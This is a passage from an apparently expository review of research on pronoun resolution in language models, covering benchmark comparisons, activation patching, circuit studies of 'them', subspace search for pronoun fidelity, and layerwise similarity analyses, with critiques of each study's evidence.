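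Training data doesn't seem to explain this. Up to 30 per cent of the Winograd test items may have been in the text that Llama learned from, but Llama also did better on Winogrande, a similar dataset with an estimated contamination close to zero. Llama didn't simply lack grammatical information either. When Porada added each candidate's grammatical gender to the prompt, accuracy on one dataset rose only from 86 to 87 per cent. Adding whether each was singular or plural didn't help.

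Porada suggests that the Winograd sentences suit language models because one can solve them by substitution. The right antecedent is the noun that would make most sense in the pronoun's place, and language models learn to predict likely words. Substitution doesn't always work for ordinary pronouns. In a story from PreCo, a husband comes home unexpectedly and his wife "quickly hides her lover in the closet of her bedroom". The second "her" has to mean the wife because the lover is evidently a man. If we replace that "her" with a blank and compare "his wife's" with "her lover's", we lose the clue given by the pronoun's gender.

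For this reason, Porada did not use prompts that replace the pronoun with a blank. The study tried four other formats, which differed in wording and in how the model's answer was determined. In one, the researcher checked the text the model wrote. In the other three, the answer was whichever candidate the model gave the higher probability. With most formats, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model outperformed an older program based on hand-written rules. Results were erratic with the format that had the model mark the referents in the text itself, and Llama did not reliably beat the older program there.

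Datasets can also differ in which words they count as referring to the same thing. In a PreCo text about melting permafrost, "trees" occurs twice, and the annotators marked both as referring to the same thing. The rules for OntoNotes, Maverick's training corpus, don't normally link two general nouns like these, so a program that had learned them perfectly would lose marks on PreCo. Porada found that such differences confuse comparisons across seven English datasets, because a drop in accuracy may mean that the program misunderstood the text or only that the annotators followed different rules.

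## What do the models' internal workings show?

Comparing outputs can show that two tests disagree, but not what inside the model produces either result. Two 2026 studies looked for the internal activity behind a model's choice of pronoun. Dang and colleagues studied the choice between "them" and a singular pronoun. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how models keep using the right pronoun for a person. Both studies changed this activity and measured the effect on the predicted pronoun.

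### How patching works

Given the text "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. It predicts the next word from the list for the last word, "at", so information about Mary and her sister has to reach that list.

Attention heads, several in each layer, carry information between words. A head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from that token and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that token's value:

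αⱼᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qⱼ · kᵢ ÷ √d) and zⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢvᵢ

Here j is the current token, i is a token the head can attend to, d is the length of the query, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the current token is "at" and a head gives a weight of .3 to "Mary" and .5 to "sister", the head's output z comes mostly from those two words.

The weights show where a head gets its information. They don't show whether the rest of the model uses it, which is why *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats changing a head as stronger evidence than looking at its weights. Activation patching does this in four steps:

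1. Run the model on the sister sentence and record the probability of "them".
2. Run it on the same sentence with "bike" in place of "sister", and save the internal activity.
3. Run the sister sentence again, but replace one head's output at one word with the saved output from the bike sentence.
4. Let the model finish, and compare the new probability of "them" with the old one.

If the probability falls from .60 to .45, the patch has reduced it by 25 per cent. The patched head may have affected the output directly or through later heads that read what it wrote. Path patching separates the two by holding the later components at their original values, so that only the direct effect remains. (Dang and colleagues write at one point that they restored the "upstream" components, but only restoring the downstream ones would isolate a direct effect.)

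### A circuit for "them"

Dang and colleagues generated 300 prompts that mention a second person, such as the sister, and 300 that mention an object instead, such as the bike. The prompts otherwise match word for word. Verbs like "waved at" don't suit a bike, so the model should prefer "her" in the bike sentence. The researchers also made versions with "with" in place of "and". They kept only the sister prompts for which the model predicted the plural pronoun, so their results describe only how it succeeds.

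Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers of 16 heads. The researchers found three kinds of head in it.

| Head | Proposed role | What interventions showed | What the attention weights suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, heads 12 and 13 | Select the pronoun | The strongest effects of any heads on the probability of "them" | "At" attends to Mary and the sister, but mainly to Mary in the bike sentence |
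| Layer 17, head 9 | Group the entities | The strongest effect of the earlier heads on the layer 23 heads | "At" attends to all of "Mary and her sister", but not to "bike" |
| Layer 13, head 6 | Link pronouns to antecedents | Responsible for about 25 per cent of the probability difference | "He" attends to John, "her" to Mary |

The third column shows that these heads affect the prediction. Layer 23 was also the only layer whose attention heads affected it directly. Patching the keys and values at "sister" sharply lowered the probability of "them", but patching the query at "at" made no difference. The effect therefore depends on the information these heads read from "sister" rather than on their query.

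The roles in the second column rest largely on the attention weights, and the evidence for the grouping head is incomplete. Dang and colleagues base its proposed role mainly on what it attends to at the word "at". But they found that the head affects the layer 23 heads through their value at the earlier word "sister", and nothing computed at "at" can change that value because the model reads from left to right. A group assembled at "at" could reach the layer 23 heads through their query, but the query made no difference. The head may group Mary and her sister when the model reads "sister", but Dang and colleagues don't discuss its attention weights at that word. They report that it attends to Mary at "and", but the model hasn't read "sister" by then.

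These interventions are also less precise than the head numbering implies. Each layer of Qwen3-1.7B has 16 heads but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by two heads, so changing one set affects both.

In another analysis, the more the layer 23 heads attended to the second entity rather than the first, the more the model preferred the plural pronoun (correlations of .78 and .77). But these correlations pool the sister and bike sentences, which differ in both attention and preferred pronoun. That difference alone would produce a correlation, even if attention did not predict pronoun preference among the sister sentences.

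Dang and colleagues measure success by the percentage change in the probability of "them", which is the same whether the lost probability goes to "her" or to "the". The pronoun share would have distinguished a change in grammatical number from a general move away from pronouns.

The circuit also may not apply to other sentences. The researchers saw similar patterns in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium and with a second sentence template, but every text joined two noun phrases. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how well circuits transfer between variants of the same task. Each variant's circuit also explained the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list recovered 93 per cent of the model's performance on that item but only 27 per cent on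 the eighth.

The circuit study includes no combined objects, so it gives no evidence about whether Qwen3 represents a train when it reads about an engine and a boxcar, or whether the grouping head would be involved. We also know little about the model's other main components, the MLPs, which process each token separately. Patching a late MLP strongly affected the prediction of "them", but Dang and colleagues did not work out what that MLP does.

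### An intervention that targets the referent

*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* bears more directly on reference because it measures the probability of names instead of pronouns. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but if the last word is "available", it refers to George. The researchers replaced "he" with a blank, swapped the model's internal state for one word between the two versions, and measured how the odds of "Paul" against "George" changed.

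In the early layers, swapping the state of the last word switched the model's prediction. Swaps at the blank began to affect the prediction at layer 6, and swaps at the two names did so from around layer 9, where the effect of the last word began to fade. Information from "successful" or "available" evidently spreads to the rest of the sentence before the model fills the blank. Swaps between synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", had no significant effect, so the model was not simply reacting to a changed word.

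The model was a version of ALBERT, which fills blanks using the words on both sides rather than writing text from left to right. It chose the right name in both versions for only 31.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 94.1 per cent for people. The layer analysis covers 58 of the 200 pairs. The method also removes the pronoun whose interpretation is being tested. Still, the study shows that an intervention study can use the referent as its target.

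### Three ways to reach the right pronoun

Trinley and colleagues took their texts from RUFF. One text mentions a technician whose pronoun is "they" and then a customer whose pronoun is "she", and the model has to fill the blank in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair".

They considered three mechanisms. A model might retrieve the pronoun that the text used for the technician, which they call group binding. It might instead repeat the most recent pronoun or choose the pronoun it associates with technicians. The table shows what each mechanism would produce in a model that associates technicians with "he".

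| Pronouns in the text | Binding | Latest pronoun | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician "he", nobody else | he | he | he |
| Technician "they", nobody else | they | they | he |
| Technician "he", then customer "she" | he | she | he |
| Technician "they", then customer "she" | they | she | he |

All three mechanisms give the right answer in the first row. In the third row, a model could ignore everything before the final sentence and still answer correctly. Only the last row requires the model to connect the pronoun with the technician.

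Correct answers can be misleading, because the models' accuracy varied widely by pronoun. When the text mentioned a second person, Llama-3.1-8B was right for 97 per cent of the people who use "they", but for only 33 per cent of those who use "he" and 24 per cent of those who use "she". Qwen2.5-7B was right for 90.5 per cent of those who use "he" but only 3.7 per cent of those who use "they". A researcher who tested Llama only with "they" would wrongly conclude that it keeps track of people almost perfectly.

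Even binding requires little understanding of who is who. The last sentence repeats the word "technician", so the model can find the earlier "technician" and copy the pronoun that went with it. Trinley and colleagues accept that this kind of binding could fail on trickier texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes several ways models retrieve such paired items, including by their position and by matching the word in the question.

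### Finding a causal subspace

The information a mechanism uses may be spread across several heads or numbers. For example, how far northeast a point lies depends on both its coordinates on an ordinary map, but on only one if we turn the map by 45 degrees. Distributed alignment search, the method Trinley and colleagues used, learns a similar rotation of the model's internal state, which has thousands of dimensions. The rotated coordinates that carry the information form a subspace.

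The method runs the model on two texts, a base and a source. It rotates both internal states, replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and lets the model finish:

h′ = R⁻¹(coordinates kept from Rh_base + coordinates taken from Rh_source)

Here h is the internal state and R is the rotation. If the technician is "they" in the base and "she" in the source, swapping the subspace for binding should change the model's answer from "they" to "she". Training adjusts R so that as many swaps as possible have the effect the hypothesis predicts, and also adjusts how many coordinates to swap. The score is the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted pronoun.

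The researchers searched six models this way and found a subspace for every mechanism in every model, with best scores from .60 to 1.00. They then trained on larger datasets, each built to isolate one mechanism by making the other two agree. On the dataset built to isolate binding, Qwen2.5-7B scored .93 for binding, but .95 for the latest pronoun and 1.00 for stereotype. A high score therefore doesn't prove the method found the intended mechanism.

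Trinley and colleagues then applied each trained rotation to the other datasets without further training. The subspace for the latest pronoun behaved differently from the other two, but those for binding and stereotype overlapped so much that the researchers describe them as behaving like one. This complicates the search for where a model tracks the referent, because the state that carries "this technician is 'they'" is hard to separate from the one that carries "technicians are usually 'he'".

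A flexible search can also find a way to change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) cites earlier work showing that edits to a subspace can activate such dormant routes.

Removing attention heads gives more direct evidence. In OLMo-2-1B, switching off 11 heads that seemed to carry the occupation's pronoun lowered accuracy from 94 to 16 per cent, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the selected heads had no more effect than switching off random ones. Each test used 50 texts. In the printed example, the technician's pronoun is the stereotypical "he", so the heads could be carrying either the stated pronoun or the stereotype.

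Switching off a single attention head that seemed to repeat the latest pronoun raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46 to 90 per cent. Trinley and colleagues conclude that repetition competes with the correct answer. But in their example for this test, the latest pronoun is also the correct one, so repeating it should help. The two versions of the example may be swapped in the table.

### What does the 91–99.5 per cent measure?

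Trinley and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula. Each possible pronoun a gets points from every mechanism that predicts it:

score(a) = w_G[if binding predicts a] + w_R[if a is the latest pronoun] + w_S[if a is the stereotype]

The weight for binding is the same for every pronoun, but the other two weights vary by pronoun. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose binding predicts "they" with a weight of 0.5, the latest pronoun is "she" with a weight of 1.2, and the stereotype is "he" with a weight of 1.0. The formula gives "she" 43 per cent, "he" 35 per cent and "they" 21 per cent. The correct pronoun, "they", gets the lowest probability even though binding contributes to the result.

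According to the researchers, the mixture predicts 91–99.5 per cent of the behaviour of ten models. This figure is the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which measures how close two sets of probabilities are, not how often the mixture gets the answer right. It can be very high even when the mixture gets the most likely pronoun wrong. If a model gives "he" 50 per cent, "she" 40 per cent and "they" 10 per cent, and the mixture swaps the figures for "he" and "she", the similarity is still about 99 per cent.

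A high score may mean little, as the figures for OLMo-2-1B show. Without context, this model preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, so its "stereotype" is the same for everyone. A formula with only the stereotype term would predict the same probabilities for every text, whoever was in it, yet it scored 99.1 per cent, compared with 99.5 for the full mixture.

The researchers obtained the probabilities by replacing the model's internal state at one layer with its state from another text. The mixture therefore describes how the model responds to those swaps, rather than how it ordinarily behaves.

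Dropping binding from the formula never lowered the similarity by more than 2.4 points, and in OLMo-2-13B the similarity rose by 2.2. Trinley and colleagues infer that the models rely mainly on the latest pronoun and the stereotype. They may be right, and the uneven accuracy for different pronouns also supports their inference. But the score barely changes when a formula ignores the text, so it is weak evidence of how small binding's contribution is.

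The task also differs from ordinary completion. The prompt asks the model to choose which pronoun from "he, she, they" should fill the blank, and the probabilities are measured where the reply begins. The model is answering a question, as in prompted interpretation, but it answers with a pronoun, as in the completion task, and never has to name a referent.

### A preference that disappears in the last layer

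Schulz measured how similar a model's internal state for a pronoun is to its state for each possible antecedent in *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?*, an abstract for the September 2026 conference *Architectures and Mechanisms for Language Processing*. The abstract uses sentences like "The pilot saw the engineer before he went home". English speakers tend to take "he" to mean the pilot, while French speakers tend to take the French equivalent to mean the engineer.

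The study tested BERT on 16 such sentences in English and CamemBERT on 16 in French. In each of the 12 layers, Schulz subtracted the pronoun's similarity to the subject from its similarity to the object, then correlated the result with how often people chose the object.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | .50 | .37 | .06 | .41 | −.07 | −.12 | −.43 | .32 | .71 | .75 | .73 | −.05 |

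The models' agreement with people is strongest in layers 9 to 11 and vanishes in layer 12. Schulz suggests that the models learn the preferences of each language, but that competing constraints interfere at the output.

The correlations are hard to interpret because they combine the two languages. French speakers chose the object more often than English speakers. If CamemBERT happens to place pronouns closer to objects than BERT does, the combined correlation will be high even if neither model can tell which of its own sentences favour the object. With one model per language, each layer provides only one comparison between languages. The swing from −.43 in layer 7 to .71 in layer 9 is a reason for caution. The abstract doesn't give correlations within each language, which would help.

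Schulz didn't measure the models' output, so it may still show the preference despite the drop in layer 12. Both models learned to fill in missing words, so their last layer may arrange information for that purpose in a way that similarity does not capture. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) raises the same possibility for words with several senses, where the distinction between senses may appear only in the step from the last layer to the predicted word.

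An earlier study, *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020), compared the internal similarity between pronouns and their antecedents with a measure of behaviour, the surprisal of the pronoun. It reported a disconnect between the two in the transformer models it tested.

BERT and CamemBERT also process the whole sentence at once, unlike the other models in this debate. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) converted the internal state at each layer into next-word probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and compared them with human reading data. One could repeat the pronoun study on models that predict the next word, using this method to measure the probability at each layer of continuations that fit only the pilot or only the engineer. This would show whether a preference appears in the upper-middle layers and then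 disappears.

### Does the same state drive the pronoun and the answer?

Both 2026 intervention studies measure success by the probability of the predicted pronoun. They can explain how a model arrives at "them", but they can't independently confirm that this probability measures reference. This is a minor problem in the sister sentence, where "them" fits hardly anyone except the two women. The problem would be serious for "it" in the engine sentence, because a patch could change the referent from the engine to the train without changing the probability of "it".

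A better test would be to find an internal state that changes the predicted pronoun and check whether it also changes the model's answer about the referent. No published study appears to have done this for pronouns. Such a test would also bear on Dang and colleagues' suggestion, from their work on ambiguous pronouns, that models may recognise an ambiguity without being able to put it into words.

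The closest existing experiment concerns models that grade text. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) examined why a model's verdict can depend on the answer format. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers identified the components that the model used in both formats. They saved these components' activity while the model gave a high rating, then inserted it while the model answered a yes-or-no question to which it would normally reply "No".

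In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to a positive one in at least 99 per cent of cases on four of five tasks, and in 66 per cent on the fifth. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in no more than 25 per cent of cases on any task. Feldhus and colleagues believe that the models form one judgement and that later, format-specific components distort it. They concede that a failed transfer could also mean that the judgement itself differs between formats.

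There is reason to expect that prediction and direct questions share only some mechanisms for pronouns too. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that instructions and worked examples for the same task engage different, partly overlapping mechanisms. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), turning a completion into a question changed which of two mechanisms prevailed in Pythia, but made less difference in Llama. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may represent whether a sentence is grammatical separately from how probable it is, so they could plausibly represent a pronoun's referent separately too.

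The pronoun experiment would be simpler than the one on grading. If the question comes after the text, the model's internal state at every word of the text is identical in both tests, because later words can't affect earlier ones. A researcher could make one patch at "sister" and measure its effect in both tests. In one run, the model continues "he waved at" and the researcher records the shares of "them" and "her". In the other, the same words are followed by a question about whether John is waving at Mary alone or at both women. The replacement state should come from "Mary with her sister" rather than the bike sentence, so that the people stay the same.

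| Effect on "them" | Effect on the answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Moves to Mary alone | Both tests draw on the same information |
| Falls | None | The information affects the choice of pronoun but not the answer |
| None | Moves to Mary alone | The answer uses information that the choice of pronoun does not |
| None | None | The patch missed the relevant state |

Quirke's results show why controls would be essential. In one test, Quirke copied the state of an attention head from a problem about adding times into one about subtracting them, which raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.21. A state from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34, so the head's state was not carrying information specific to addition. The equivalent control here is to patch in a state from another "and" sentence with different people, which should not change either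 result.

For the engine sentence, the researcher would take the replacement state from the "detached" version and, as a third measurement, compare the probability of continuations that fit only the train with that of continuations that fit only the engine. If the patch moved both the answer and the continuations from the train to the engine without changing the share of "it", the model would have an interpretation of "it" that the completion task can't detect.
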